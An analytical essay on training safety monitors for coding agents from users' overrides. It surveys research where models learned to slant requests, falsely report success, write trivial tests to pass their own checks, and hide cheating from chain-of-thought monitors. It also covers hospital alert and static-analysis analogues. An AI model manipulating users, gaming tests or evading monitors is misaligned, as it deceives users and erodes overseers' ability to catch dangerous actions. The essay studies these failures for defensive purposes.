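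For a monitor, the counterfactual label would be the decision the user would have made after a plain request. If the monitor were trained on that label, the proposer in the 11-task example would earn 6.8 on average from the last ten tasks, however it worded the first request. It would still earn 7.48 in total with plain requests, but 7.42 if it slanted the first one, so it would no longer gain by slanting.

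Nobody observes the counterfactual decision, but Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent can estimate it if the mechanisms that produce feedback work the same way in the real and the imagined case. A vendor could learn about those mechanisms by sending some users a standard request in place of the proposer's wording. The method could also discard good labels, because a counterfactual learner may ignore a correction that the user wouldn't have made in the imagined case. For example, if the user overrides a block because the proposer honestly explains that a branch is private, that explanation is useful, but a standard request might leave it out.

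The remedy also does not make users better judges. In the simulations by Armstrong and colleagues, the counterfactual agent always followed the mother's answer, which the experiment defined as correct. A monitor trained on the counterfactual decisions of tired users would still learn any mistakes they made, even though the proposer had not influenced those decisions.

### Where the pressure would come from

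The proposer in the 11-task example earns credit for all eleven tasks, but many training methods would not give it that credit. Reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour according to the rewards that follow within an episode, which is one start-to-finish run during training. If each episode contains a single task and the vendor retrains the monitor between episodes, the later gain does not affect the proposer's training. Training then compares 0.62 with 0.68 and favours the plain request.

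In this example, training favours slanting only if the episode spans the monitor's retraining. This could happen if an agent works on one project for weeks, the monitor adapts during that time, and the agent's reward depends on the whole project.

A fixed monitor with standing exceptions can create the same incentive. If the developer answers the first request with "don't ask again", the other ten actions run without review, and the payoffs are the same as under retraining. This may be the more immediate problem, since all eleven tasks could fall within one session. But the damage is easier to contain because she can delete the exception.

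Selection between versions of the proposer can also favour slanting. Suppose a vendor releases a version that makes plain requests, then one that happens to slant them. The monitor adapts to each in turn through retraining. Over 11 tasks, the later version averages 0.89 a task and the earlier one 0.68, so the vendor keeps the later version and builds on it. The vendor's comparison includes the monitor's retraining, even though no training episode did.

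This requires each version to have its own monitor, or at least its own period with the monitor. If the vendor tests both versions side by side under one shared monitor, both benefit equally from the leniency that slanting produces. Only the slanting version has the drawbacks of slanting, so it does worse in the comparison. A vendor can remove the advantage of slanting by comparing versions this way or under a fixed monitor.

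The proposer need not intend any of this. Requests vary in their wording, and if slanted ones precede higher rewards, training makes them more common. The model may not represent the monitor's training at all. Everitt and colleagues leave open whether an agent needs advanced causal reasoning to act on such incentives, and note that competence often comes before comprehension. A model that did want a more lenient monitor might slant its requests even if training never rewarded it for doing so. Experiments are needed to establish whether models trained on users' approval do learn to slant their requests.

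### Training with a short horizon

If the incentive depends on later tasks, the vendor could stop rewarding the proposer for them. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, develop this idea at Google DeepMind. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses an action to maximise its immediate reward plus the expected rewards of all later steps. MONA leaves out the later rewards and maximises

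*r*ᴵ + *r*ᴬ,

where *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward and *r*ᴬ is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be in future. The agent can still learn steps that pay off only later, provided the overseer can see why they are useful. But the overseer must not wait to see how things turn out.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent's training objective gives it no incentive, when choosing an action, to control later states or rewards. In the 11-task example, this removes the value of retraining the monitor, and plain requests again score higher, 0.68 to 0.62, if the overseer's judgement doesn't reintroduce the later gain.

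MONA was tested on three artificial problems. In the one closest to override training, an agent helps set the standard by which it will later be judged. The agent, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote tests for a programming problem and then code to pass them. A second model checked that the tests were correct, but not that they covered the problem. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learned to write trivial tests and then code that passed them without solving the problem. The agent trained with MONA scored lower on its own tests but higher on a separate set of good ones.

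In another experiment, the agent summarised a loan application and then decided on it using only the summary. A monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality. In the invented data, nationality predicted the right decision every time, and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. The ordinary agent got close to a perfect score while rarely triggering the monitor, by describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The MONA agent scored about 70%, and changing the nationality on the application didn't affect its decisions.

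The experiment is better evidence that ordinary reinforcement learning can teach an agent to influence a later decision through slanted wording than that the penalty taught the agent to hide what it was doing. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the penalty and rewarded mentions of nationality, yet the agent still slanted its tone instead of mentioning nationality. They suspect that the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training.

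### Persuasion within a single step

A proposer that ignores later tasks can still gain from manipulating the user on the current one. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a MONA agent still has an incentive to manipulate its source of approval, for example by making a human rater think an action will turn out well. In the 11-task example, such a proposer makes plain requests only because slanting subtracts 0.3 from its earnings, more than the 0.24 it adds on one task. If slanting subtracted 0.2, a slanted request would earn 0.72 and a plain one 0.68, so the proposer would slant every time. Training on the resulting overrides would loosen the monitor even though the proposer wasn't aiming for that.

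The proposer's incentives therefore depend largely on who supplies the approval. Farquhar and colleagues define a step as ending when the agent receives a reward or a response it can act on. By that definition, a request for an override is a complete step, and the action that follows belongs to the next one. The vendor could have an independent overseer judge the request, including whether it states the risk. A slanted request would then be rewarded only if it also impressed the overseer. If the vendor instead counts the user's override as approval, the proposer is rewarded for persuading the user.

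In a further loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's judgement with the loan decisions that a frozen model made from the agent's summaries. The agent was still myopic, but it learned to slant its summaries so that the frozen model's decisions reflected nationality. A user whose override determines the proposer's reward is in the same position as the frozen model.

Even an independent overseer can reintroduce the later gain by anticipating it when deciding what to approve. Daniel Filan, a podcast host, raised this problem with David Lindner, one of MONA's developers. One of Filan's examples was an AI that sets up a corporate structure. An overseer might approve the first step because they correctly foresee profits but don't notice that those profits depend on something improper. Lindner agreed that expected outcomes can influence approval in this way, but found it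 hard to think of plausible cases in which someone predicts the result well and misses the improper means of reaching it.

Override training seems to be such a case. An overseer can easily foresee that an override now will mean fewer interruptions later, and may count this as a benefit, but will find it much harder to foresee which dangerous push the more lenient monitor will let through. In the 11-task example, an overseer who estimated the total reward over all the tasks would score the slanted request at 9.82 and the plain one at 7.48, and myopic training on those scores would teach the proposer to slant its requests. To prevent this, the overseer would have to judge requests by their honesty and the risk of the action, and give no credit for making the monitor more lenient.

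In a post about MONA, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah also say that it comes with no guarantees, since an agent might pursue long-term goals that its training never rewarded. MONA can also reduce performance, because the agent won't learn good strategies that its overseer can't recognise as good. In early 2025, its developers thought it was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time. It also wouldn't prevent selection between versions, since a vendor can train every version myopically and still compare them over months in which the monitor adapts.

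*Defining Monitorable and Useful Goals* (Hudson, 2025) proposes a different reward that would discourage persuasion even within one step. The agent can cancel the monitor's intervention without penalty. Training scores each action as if the agent had cancelled the intervention, then adds a small bonus if it didn't. In the 11-task example, the risky action would score 1 after a plain request and 0.7 after a slanted one, because training would score the action as if it ran in both cases and slanting subtracts 0.3. The proposer would have no reason to slant its request, however easily it could sway the user.

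Hudson offers a theoretical argument without experiments, and describes the case for training on what monitors catch as far from rigorous. If slanting a request has no downside for the proposer, the slanted request scores the same as an unslanted one, so this reward does not discourage slanting. The proposal also makes the monitor more important. Because training scores every action as though it will run, the proposer learns to attempt the risky action in all eleven tasks, and only the monitor and the user can stop it.

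## Experiments on training from user approval and from monitor verdicts

Researchers have tested parts of this loop separately. Some rewarded a model when users approved of its output, which puts the model in the position of a proposer that gains from overrides. Others rewarded a model for getting past a monitor. A direct test of override training would retrain the monitor on users' overrides while the proposer adapted to it, and none of the experiments described here did that. They are therefore much better evidence about how the proposer changes than about how the monitor does.

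### Thumbs-ups from simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small chat model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing the users. They updated the chat model after each round of conversations, then ran another round. Their method needs only a good or bad mark on each conversation, which is much the same signal that an override log provides.

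In the setting closest to a coding agent, users asked the model to book something, such as a flight. The booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see, and users tended to give a thumbs-down if the model reported it. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to question whether the trip was a good idea. In the other settings it learned to encourage drug use or theft when the user wanted encouragement, to leave out the drawbacks of harmful choices, and to agree with extreme political views. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, even though the model had already been through safety training. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters showed the same pattern.

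The researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour. The experiments therefore show what training does when users approve of bad behaviour, but they provide little evidence of how often real users do so.

However, a model may learn harmful behaviour even if few users reward it. In one version, users talked to the model as they would to a therapist, and only 2% of them gave positive ratings to harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from what they said about themselves and gave them harmful encouragement, while behaving appropriately with everyone else. On public tests for flattery and toxicity, it scored about the same as before training.

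A proposer could do the same with overrides. In the 11-task example, users override 20% of blocks after a plain request and 80% after a slanted one. If only 2% of users respond to slanting, and the proposer slants its requests only to them, the overall override rate rises from 20% to 21.2%, an increase that a vendor could easily attribute to chance. A monitor shared by all users would become only slightly more lenient. But if the vendor trained a separate monitor for each user, the people who are easiest to persuade would have the most lenient monitors. Williams and colleagues expect the harm they found to get worse with models fitted to individual users.

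They also tried two ways to repair the training. Mixing in standard safety data, up to 75% of the total, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the model's benchmark scores. They then used GPT-4o-mini as a judge to discard harmful conversations before training, much as a vendor might use a second model to clean an override log. This often helped, but in the booking setting the model stopped falsely claiming success and instead steered users away from booking, which the judge was worse at detecting. In the therapy and political settings, the judge removed much of the harmful material, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline conversations that remained.

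### Evaluators with a time limit

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used real people as judges in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a model learns to produce output that people rate highly. The researchers trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs.

For the questions, the reward came from a second model that predicted human judgements. There were two versions of this model, one based on people's assessments of similar answers and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two chatbots' replies. For the programs, the reward depended on passing two easy tests, because a pilot study had found that people check code by writing a few simple tests.

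Afterwards, 35 readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 engineering and computer science students had ten minutes for each program. They earned more for correct judgements, and nobody told them whether an output came from before or after the training.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval, percentage points | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
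|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific judgements | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The last two columns cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the evaluators judged wrong outputs for the same questions.

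Carelessness doesn't explain the result. The readers used their full three minutes both times, and the students spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds, up from 540). Reinforcement learning itself doesn't seem to be the cause either. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for being correct, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often.

These figures also suggest that the earlier correction for label noise could quickly go out of date, because it depends on users' refusal rates. The students rejected 70.4% of the wrong programs before the training and 52.1% after it. Suppose a vendor measures refusal rates of 70.4% for dangerous actions and 3% for safe ones, and wants to block anything more likely dangerous than not. It should block any action that users are predicted to refuse more than 36.7% of the time. If the proposer's training lowers the refusal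 rate for dangerous actions to 52.1%, an action that users refuse 36.7% of the time has a 69% chance of being dangerous. A monitor retrained on the new decisions but with the old cut-off would let through any action with less than a 69% chance of being dangerous.

The effect may be larger or smaller for coding agents. A user who considers an override usually wants the action to run, while the students had no reason to want a program to be correct. But the user has also just read a warning from the monitor, which the students hadn't.

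Wen and colleagues also tested a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. A similar probe had scored 99.3%, where guessing would score 50%, at finding flawed programs by a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write them. Their probe did about as well as guessing on programs from the model in the table. A vendor that tests its monitor only on deliberately slanted requests could likewise overestimate how well it handles slanting that a proposer picks up in training.

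### Flattery in ordinary use

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become excessively flattering. OpenAI said one cause was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company had made several changes at once, so it is unclear how much the ratings contributed. Still, the episode shows that a large vendor can train on user approval, test the result and release it before recognising the problem.

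Users can also give favourable ratings to conversations in which they are harmed. Mitchell and colleagues cite Sharma and colleagues' analysis of real conversations with Claude, which found users whose beliefs, values or actions drifted away from reality while they rated the conversations favourably.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that coding agents and similar systems could develop a worse version of this problem. Tired overseers approve plans that are easy to skim. If developers treat those approvals as success, training favours confident summaries and oversimplified plans, which make careful oversight even harder. This Goodhart pressure can arise without any developer intending it. Their August 2026 paper bases the argument on other people's findings, and they haven't measured this feedback loop.

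They do suggest looking for it by tracking whether an agent's style becomes more confident or easier to skim as the user shows signs of fatigue. A vendor could run this check on override requests without deciding whether each action was safe. A positive result would be hard to interpret, since shorter messages late in a session may reflect simpler work. But the vendor could compare versions of the proposer on the same tasks. If a newer version simplified more for tired users, that would be a reason to stop using their approvals as reward.

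### Reward for avoiding the monitor's flags

A proposer can also learn directly from the monitor if its reward depends on the monitor's verdicts. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues tested this at OpenAI in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. Their agents were reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they act, and they had to make a set of software tests pass. The monitor was GPT-4o, prompted to look for cheating, such as skipping tests instead of fixing the code.

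The researchers first used the monitor on a frontier model in training, to find and close loopholes. The monitor caught 95% of the instances of two widespread cheats when given both the agent's chain of thought and its actions, and 60% when given only the actions.

The researchers then trained a less advanced agent and rewarded it only if it passed the tests without triggering the monitor. In this experiment, the monitor could read the agent's chain of thought but not its actions. To find out when the agent had actually cheated, they undid its changes to the tests and reran the tests.

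An agent trained without the monitor in its reward learned to cheat, and the monitor eventually caught nearly all of the cheating. The agent whose reward depended on avoiding detection cheated less and solved more tasks honestly. But it still cheated at a substantial rate, and the monitor eventually caught almost none of it.

This monitor was fixed, and it became almost useless because the agent adapted to it. Refusing to train a monitor on overrides therefore doesn't protect it if the vendor trains the proposer on the monitor's verdicts.

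Baker and colleagues also compared this agent with one whose reward did not depend on the monitor, giving each up to 32 attempts to produce a solution the monitor would accept. Early in training, the agent with the monitor in its reward solved more tasks honestly and cheated no more often. About a quarter of the way through, its rate of accepted cheating began to rise quickly, while the other agent's stayed low. By the middle of training, however, the other agent often failed to produce an acceptable solution in 32 attempts.

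A developer could in principle stop at the quarter mark and keep the benefit. The researchers could identify that point because they had a separate way to detect cheating. A developer with only the monitor's flags could not tell an agent that has stopped cheating from one that the monitor no longer catches. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) therefore recommends that developers of frontier reasoning models put no strong pressure directly on the chain of thought, and treat even light pressure with extreme caution.

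Josh Levy objected in a comment on the work that recall may have dropped so severely because the monitor couldn't see the agent's actions. An agent that has to deceive a monitor about both its reasoning and its actions might find it easier to solve the task honestly. Claude Code's monitor does roughly the reverse, reading the proposed commands but not the proposer's prose. A proposer would have to change the commands themselves to get past it, so the near-zero recall can't be assumed to apply to it.

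A vendor could also make a monitor part of the reward by accident. If a coding agent trains with the monitor switched on, a blocked action doesn't run, and the agent may fail the task. The block then acts as a penalty, even if the vendor never writes one into the reward. Baker and colleagues applied much the same pressure on purpose, although an agent that can choose a safe alternative has an honest way to avoid the penalty.

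### Pressure on the output alone

*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that training can make a model's reasoning less informative even when only the output is judged and the chain of thought is left alone. A model that learns to produce safe-looking output may generalise and make its reasoning look safe too. When safe-looking reasoning makes safe-looking output more likely, rewarding the output can also reinforce the reasoning. Two changes to the training countered these effects and gave a better combination of monitorability and task performance than ordinary training.

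The loss of information can also extend to unfamiliar tasks. Experiments in 2026 rewarded two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, for answers that exploited leaked information and penalised them for revealing that they had done so. On kinds of task absent from the training, including medical questions, the models could still exploit such information while a monitor of their reasoning flagged very little. The effect appeared whether the penalty applied to the reasoning or only to the summary shown to the user. But it varied between tasks, and the tasks were multiple-choice questions designed to be exploitable, so the experiments show that this failure is possible but do not measure how common it is.

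Training on user approval can also distort a model's reasoning. Williams and colleagues trained their chat models without a chain of thought, then asked one to reason before it replied. Its reasoning nearly always justified the harmful advice, usually as being good for the user. They caution that written reasoning may not reflect what drives a model's behaviour. Still, approval training could weaken a monitor that relies on the proposer's reasoning, even if the monitor took no part in that training.

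A vendor that uses overrides only to reward the proposer, and leaves the monitor fixed, might assume that the monitor is safe because its verdicts never enter the reward. If the monitor reads the proposer's reasoning, the vendor needs to test that assumption after each round of training. If the monitor reads only the user's messages and the proposed commands, distorted reasoning can't mislead it directly, though the proposer may still learn to choose different commands.

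### Whether to train against monitors at all

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI, argues in *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025) that developers should train a model on its final output and never on the method it used or on the tools that reveal that method. Developers use those tools to find out when a model is misbehaving. Training on them teaches the model to defeat them, and developers can then no longer see the model's reasoning where it matters most.

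Mowshowitz applies the rule broadly, counting any use of the monitor's findings that affects this model or another as some pressure, including repairs to loopholes the monitor revealed. Baker and colleagues also say such repairs might add pressure, since fixing only the cheats a monitor finds could leave the model with those it misses, but they had found no evidence of this. A strict version of the rule would be very hard to follow, because a developer who can't act on a monitor's findings gets little from having one. Mowshowitz acknowledges this and treats the pressure as something to use sparingly.

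*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* takes a more permissive view of training against chain-of-thought (CoT) monitors. It argues that all training towards good behaviour uses an imperfect proxy for it, such as a judge's opinion of an answer, so developers must choose which proxies to use in training and which to hold back for evaluation. A proxy becomes much less informative once a model has trained on it, so a developer needs others that fail in different ways.

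An example by Matt MacDermott, which the post discusses, shows why holding a test back from training can help. In the example, 100 out of 1,000 trained models are aligned, meaning that they have the intended goals. A test passes 90 of those 100, and 90 of the 900 misaligned models. If the developer keeps only the models that pass, the chance that a given one is aligned rises from 10% to 50%. If the developer instead trains every model to pass, and passing is easy to learn without becoming aligned, all 1,000 pass and the chance stays at 10%.

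The example assumes that training on the test does nothing to make models aligned. If training raised the share of aligned models from 10% to 60%, it would work better than selection, even though the test would have become worthless. Selection also applies some pressure. Baker and colleagues point out that discarding flagged outputs leaves the bad behaviour that the monitor can't detect, and that enough selection can in principle change the results as much as reinforcement learning does.

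Some experiments support the permissive view. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* summarises work by FAR.AI, a research organisation, that rewarded models for answers that a lie detector didn't flag. When the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies, the models learned to evade it and lied more than 85% of the time. They lied less than 25% of the time when the detector caught more than about 80% of lies, or when training kept them close to their original behaviour. In an Anthropic experiment, a model was trained to get sabotaged code past two monitors, one that read its reasoning and one that read its code. The model couldn't use its reasoning to succeed more often without alerting the first monitor. A language model filled in the details of these experiments for the post, so the exact thresholds deserve less weight than the general pattern that strong and varied detectors are harder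 to evade.

Override training would weaken that protection, because it can lower a monitor's recall. A vendor that also rewards the proposer for passing the monitor would then be training the proposer against a detector that keeps getting weaker, and FAR.AI's models learned to evade detection when the detector was weak.

The post also quotes Kaufmann and colleagues, who separate the reward for a model's final output from any reward for its chain of thought. They found that monitoring became less effective when the two rewards conflicted. A reward for finishing the task conflicts with a penalty for alerting the monitor whenever the quickest way to finish is one the monitor would block. They don't conflict if the safe route works equally well, so the danger depends on the tasks as well as the monitor.

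The two sides disagree less about deployed monitors than about training in general. Both want the developer to keep some detector out of training, and the monitor that decides whether a real force push goes ahead is an obvious candidate, because its verdict matters most when nobody has another way to check. So even someone who accepts training on proxies has good reason to leave that monitor's verdicts out of the proposer's reward.

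### When the monitor changes too

In the experiments with users and monitors above, the source of reward followed the same rules throughout. The simulated users responded the same way from round to round, and OpenAI's monitor kept the same prompt. Under override training, the monitor changes too, depending on users' decisions.

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* quotes Neel Nanda, who studies the internal workings of models at Google DeepMind, on a related case. A developer could train a model against a fixed probe, or retrain the probe every 100 steps to keep up with the model. Nanda expects retraining to make the technique more effective, but he worries more about its side effects than about those of using a fixed probe. A developer who trains against a fixed probe can probably build a new one that works afterward, but a model that has had to evade a long series of probes may have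 become hard to probe at all.

The case for training a monitor on overrides is weaker than the case for retraining a probe. A developer retrains a probe on examples known to be good or bad, so that it catches what the model has learned to hide. A monitor retrained on overrides learns to accept whatever the proposer has persuaded users to accept. Nanda's worry would apply more directly to a vendor that retrained its monitor on reviewers' labels and also rewarded the proposer for passing the monitor's checks.

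Whether these results apply depends mainly on how the proposer is trained. If a vendor trains the monitor on overrides but never rewards the proposer for overrides or for avoiding blocks, these experiments give no reason to expect the proposer to become more persuasive, though the problems with noisy and selective labels would remain. If overrides are part of the proposer's reward, the approval experiments apply fairly directly, but they can't show how large the effect would be in current models because they used small models from 2024 or earlier. A more capable model might be better at persuading users, or its other training might make it more honest.

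The experiments also provide little evidence about whether a proposer would slant a request to loosen the monitor for later tasks. Williams and colleagues rewarded their models over one or two turns of conversation, so the persuasion they observed was for an immediate reward. When they tried up to ten steps, the training became unstable, and harmful behaviour was not significantly more common.

A direct test could use simulated users and actions whose danger the researchers already know. It would need four versions:

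| | Proposer stays the same | Proposer trains on overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor stays the same | Measures ordinary performance | Measures learned persuasion |
| Monitor retrains on overrides | Measures the effect of noisy and selective labels | Measures the complete loop |

In each version, the researchers would measure recall on all dangerous actions, including those that the monitor allowed. Suppose recall fell from 85% to 70% when only the monitor learned, and from 85% to 80% when only the proposer did. If the two effects added up, recall in the complete loop would be 65%. A fall to 40% would mean that the proposer and monitor were making each other worse, and a vendor that tested them separately would miss most of the drop.

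## The case for learning from overrides, and the cost of a fixed monitor

A vendor can avoid many of these dangers by never training its monitor on overrides. But a fixed monitor repeats its mistakes until somebody corrects it. Before then, users can switch it off or write a rule so broad that the monitor no longer matters. A monitor that users leave on may prevent more damage than a somewhat better one that they switch off.

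### What users do about interruptions

According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had, as of June 2026, written at least one rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that 5% allow every shell command and another 43% allow anything that starts with an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly the same. It doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those who wrote a rule. If they are shares of all users, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote one this broad; otherwise about half did, or roughly a quarter of all users. In addition, 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the permission checks.

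OpenAI has seen the same behaviour. Trębacz and colleagues report that frustrated Codex users switch to Full Access mode, in which the sandbox no longer stops anything. They also found a settings file that always allowed a command that launches a second Codex agent with its checks turned off.

In an earlier post about a model that reviews code, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, argue that defences often fail because they are so impractical that people choose not to use them. They accepted lower recall from their reviewer in exchange for fewer false alarms. They want it to make the comments that maximise

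*P*(correct) × saving − cost of checking − *P*(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

Under this formula alone, a monitor would block quite freely. Suppose a destructive force push takes up eight hours of a colleague's time, checking any block takes the user five minutes, and a false alarm wastes another ten. Blocking is then worthwhile whenever the chance that the push is destructive exceeds about 3%. But the formula doesn't account for users who get annoyed and switch the monitor off.

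The loss of protection from users turning a monitor off can be large. If a monitor blocks 90% of dangerous actions while it is on, but users turn it off in a quarter of sessions, it blocks 67.5% overall. A more lenient monitor that blocks 80% while it is on, and stays on in 95% of sessions, blocks 76% overall. These totals hold if dangerous actions are equally common in sessions with and without the monitor. If people who turn the monitor off also do riskier work, the lenient monitor's advantage is larger.

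Claude Code also stops relying on the monitor, without the user choosing this, after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. It then asks the user about each action instead. A run of false alarms therefore means that people make the decisions, and in Anthropic's study they caught far fewer dangerous commands than the monitor did.

All this is a strong reason to reduce false alarms, but a weaker one to train on overrides. Anthropic's figures describe users' reactions to ordinary permission prompts, which are far more frequent than a monitor's blocks. In OpenAI's snapshot of 10,000 actions, the monitor replaced 720 approval requests with 3 interruptions. Gusto adopted Claude Code's monitor because constant prompts were pushing its engineers to bypass the checks. So a fixed monitor already removes most of the interruptions behind Anthropic's figures, and those figures don't show how many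 people would abandon a monitor that stops them three times in 10,000 actions. There are also other ways to reduce the remaining false alarms, such as a second stage of review like the one in Anthropic's monitor.

The code reviewer is also an imperfect model for a monitor. It only comments, so a colleague or a test may still catch a bug it misses, but data may be gone if a monitor misses a deletion.

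### Knowledge that only the user has

An override can supply information that nobody at the vendor has. A developer may know that the team rebuilds its test database every night, or that a server with "prod" in its name is a copy for training new staff. Local knowledge matters for hospital alerts too. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a reminder to check a new patient's home medicines. The reminder appeared if a doctor started the task before the pharmacist had finished. Another alert, about suicide risk, relied on the patient's general list of diagnoses rather than the reason for the admission. A designer who had never worked on the ward could easily miss either problem. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* cautions against equating overrides with inattention, since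 some reflect a known exception or a justified clinical decision.

Users can already record some of this knowledge as standing exceptions, but they tend to do it badly. Someone tired of approving harmless Python scripts writes a rule that allows all Python. A model trained on twenty such approvals might learn something narrower, such as that scripts in the project's test folder are safe. Nobody would have to put the pattern into words, or even notice it. This argument does support override training itself, because it depends on the monitor generalising from examples.

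What a monitor learns from one team's overrides may not apply to another team. One team's "prod" server may be a harmless copy while another's handles payments, so a vendor that trains a single monitor on both teams' overrides will teach it an average that is wrong for each. This is a reason to give each team its own monitor, or at least to keep separate information about each team. But at OpenAI's rate, a team whose agents take 10,000 actions a day would see only about three blocks a day that the user has reason to override. That is plenty for someone compiling a list of the team's servers, but it is not much data for retraining a language model.

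A monitor can often look up the fact behind an override instead. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* does this for allergy warnings. A record that a patient has already taken a drug without trouble is evidence that a warning about it is a false alarm, however doctors usually respond to such warnings. Anthropic has made similar changes to its monitor, which now receives the repository's current state before a command that could discard uncommitted work, and checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted before a push. In the force-push example, the monitor could check whether anyone else has added commits to the branch. That would give it much of the information the developer has, and the check would stay correct if a colleague joined the project.

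### Hospital software that predicts overrides

Hospitals have a strong motive to learn from overrides, because doctors dismiss as many as 96% of medication alerts in some systems, according to *The use of artificial intelligence to optimize medication alerts*. *Machine Learning Approach to Reduce Alert Fatigue* trained several kinds of model to predict how doctors would respond to alerts, using 6,453 prescriptions that had set off an alert at a teaching hospital in Taiwan between August 2018 and May 2019. The neural network predicted the responses very well. A hospital could use such a model to hide the alerts that doctors would dismiss anyway.

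*Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* reports that single-site studies have also shown it is feasible to build software that learns each prescriber's habits. Like the earlier finding about permission decisions, these results show that people's responses follow patterns a model can learn.

They don't show that hiding the alerts is safe, since the chart reviews described earlier found many overrides inappropriate. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that models that rely on users' responses may perpetuate poor clinical decisions. To justify hiding an alert, a hospital would need to compare the model's predictions with reviewers' judgements or patients' outcomes.

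### A system that turns each rejection into a number

*NPO* (Gaikwad and Doke, 2025) describes a more complete learning loop. NPO (Network Performance Optimizer) recommends repairs in large data-centre networks, such as taking a faulty link out of service. Engineers can endorse a recommendation or press a "red button" to reject it. The paper calls a rejection an override, but it is the opposite of an override as defined here, because it stops an action the software recommended.

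NPO keeps a score *R* between 0 and 1 for each type of situation, and updates it after every response:

*R* ← *R* + η(*y* − *R*),

where *y* is 1 for an endorsement, 0 for a rejection and something in between for a neutral or missing response, and η sets the size of the step. With η = 0.1, one rejection lowers a score of 0.9 to 0.81. NPO makes a recommendation only if the score is above a threshold, and it adjusts the threshold too, favouring values that have led to more endorsements and fewer rejections.

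In simulation, disagreement between NPO and the feedback fell steadily when rejections triggered retraining, and didn't fall when the model never learned. But the simulation generated a rejection when NPO's score differed greatly from a "true" score, so it tested only whether NPO can learn from people who are mostly right.

Gaikwad and Doke report that the deployed system cut the average repair time for performance incidents by 33% and predicted traffic imbalances with 92% precision and 88% recall. Over 12 months, engineers rejected 16 recommendations, less than 1% of the total. Each rejection triggered retraining, but 16 labels a year can't explain much of a 33% improvement, and they don't compare the system with a deployed version that didn't learn. Most of the benefit probably comes from recommendations that were already good.

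The mathematical guarantees are also weaker than they appear. Gaikwad and Doke argue that *R* converges to the average label, which is roughly right if the steps shrink over time. They also claim that the gap between the label and the score shrinks to zero, which can't be true if people sometimes respond differently to the same situation. More importantly, if the people who supply the labels judge poorly, the average label will be poor too.

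Gaikwad and Doke acknowledge this dependence. They assume the feedback is trustworthy because engineers' decisions in these networks leave an audit trail and failures lead to formal investigations. They warn that gamed or misunderstood feedback could reinforce bad behaviour. Few users of coding agents work under comparable scrutiny.

NPO also has a separate safety policy engine, which rejects any recommendation that breaks the organisation's rules, for instance by removing a link where there is little spare capacity. This engine serves as the monitor, and feedback never changes it, so NPO learns what engineers prefer only within the limits the engine sets. The system is therefore good evidence for training a proposer on the decisions of accountable experts, but it doesn't test training a monitor on them.

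### "Not useful" at Google

Google has learned from false-positive marks for years without training anything on them. *Tricorder* (Sadowski, van Gogh and colleagues, 2015) describes the company's platform for static analysis (checking code for problems without running it). Engineers throughout Google write the checks, and the results appear as comments when a colleague reviews a proposed change. Each comment has a "Not useful" link. Clicking it counts against the check and offers the developer a form for reporting the problem to the check's writers. Depending on the check, between 10% and 60% of clicks led to a report.

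Google summarises the clicks as a rate:

not-useful rate = "Not useful" ÷ ("Not useful" + "Please fix" + "Apply fix").

"Please fix" is a request from the colleague reviewing the change, and "Apply fix" accepts a correction that the software suggests. A check with a rate of 10% or more goes on probation, and its writers have to show progress. Above 25%, the Tricorder team may switch the check off, although the team usually helps the writers repair it instead. In 2014 the overall rate was typically about 5%. A bug in a check of code documentation made that check's rate jump. Its developer traced the cause from the reports and click logs and released a fix nine weeks after the bug appeared.

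Google took false alarms this seriously because they had ruined an earlier tool. Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues (2018), in *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google*, describe three failed attempts to make FindBugs, a program that looks for bugs in Java code, part of engineers' routine. In a company-wide effort in 2009, engineers reviewed 3,954 of its warnings and fixed 640 of the problems, about 16%. A later version showed the warnings during code review, but developers lost confidence in it because of false alarms. Google now allows up to 10% false alarms for checks that comment on code and essentially none for checks that stop it from compiling. A monitor also stops people from working, so by this standard it should have very few false alarms.

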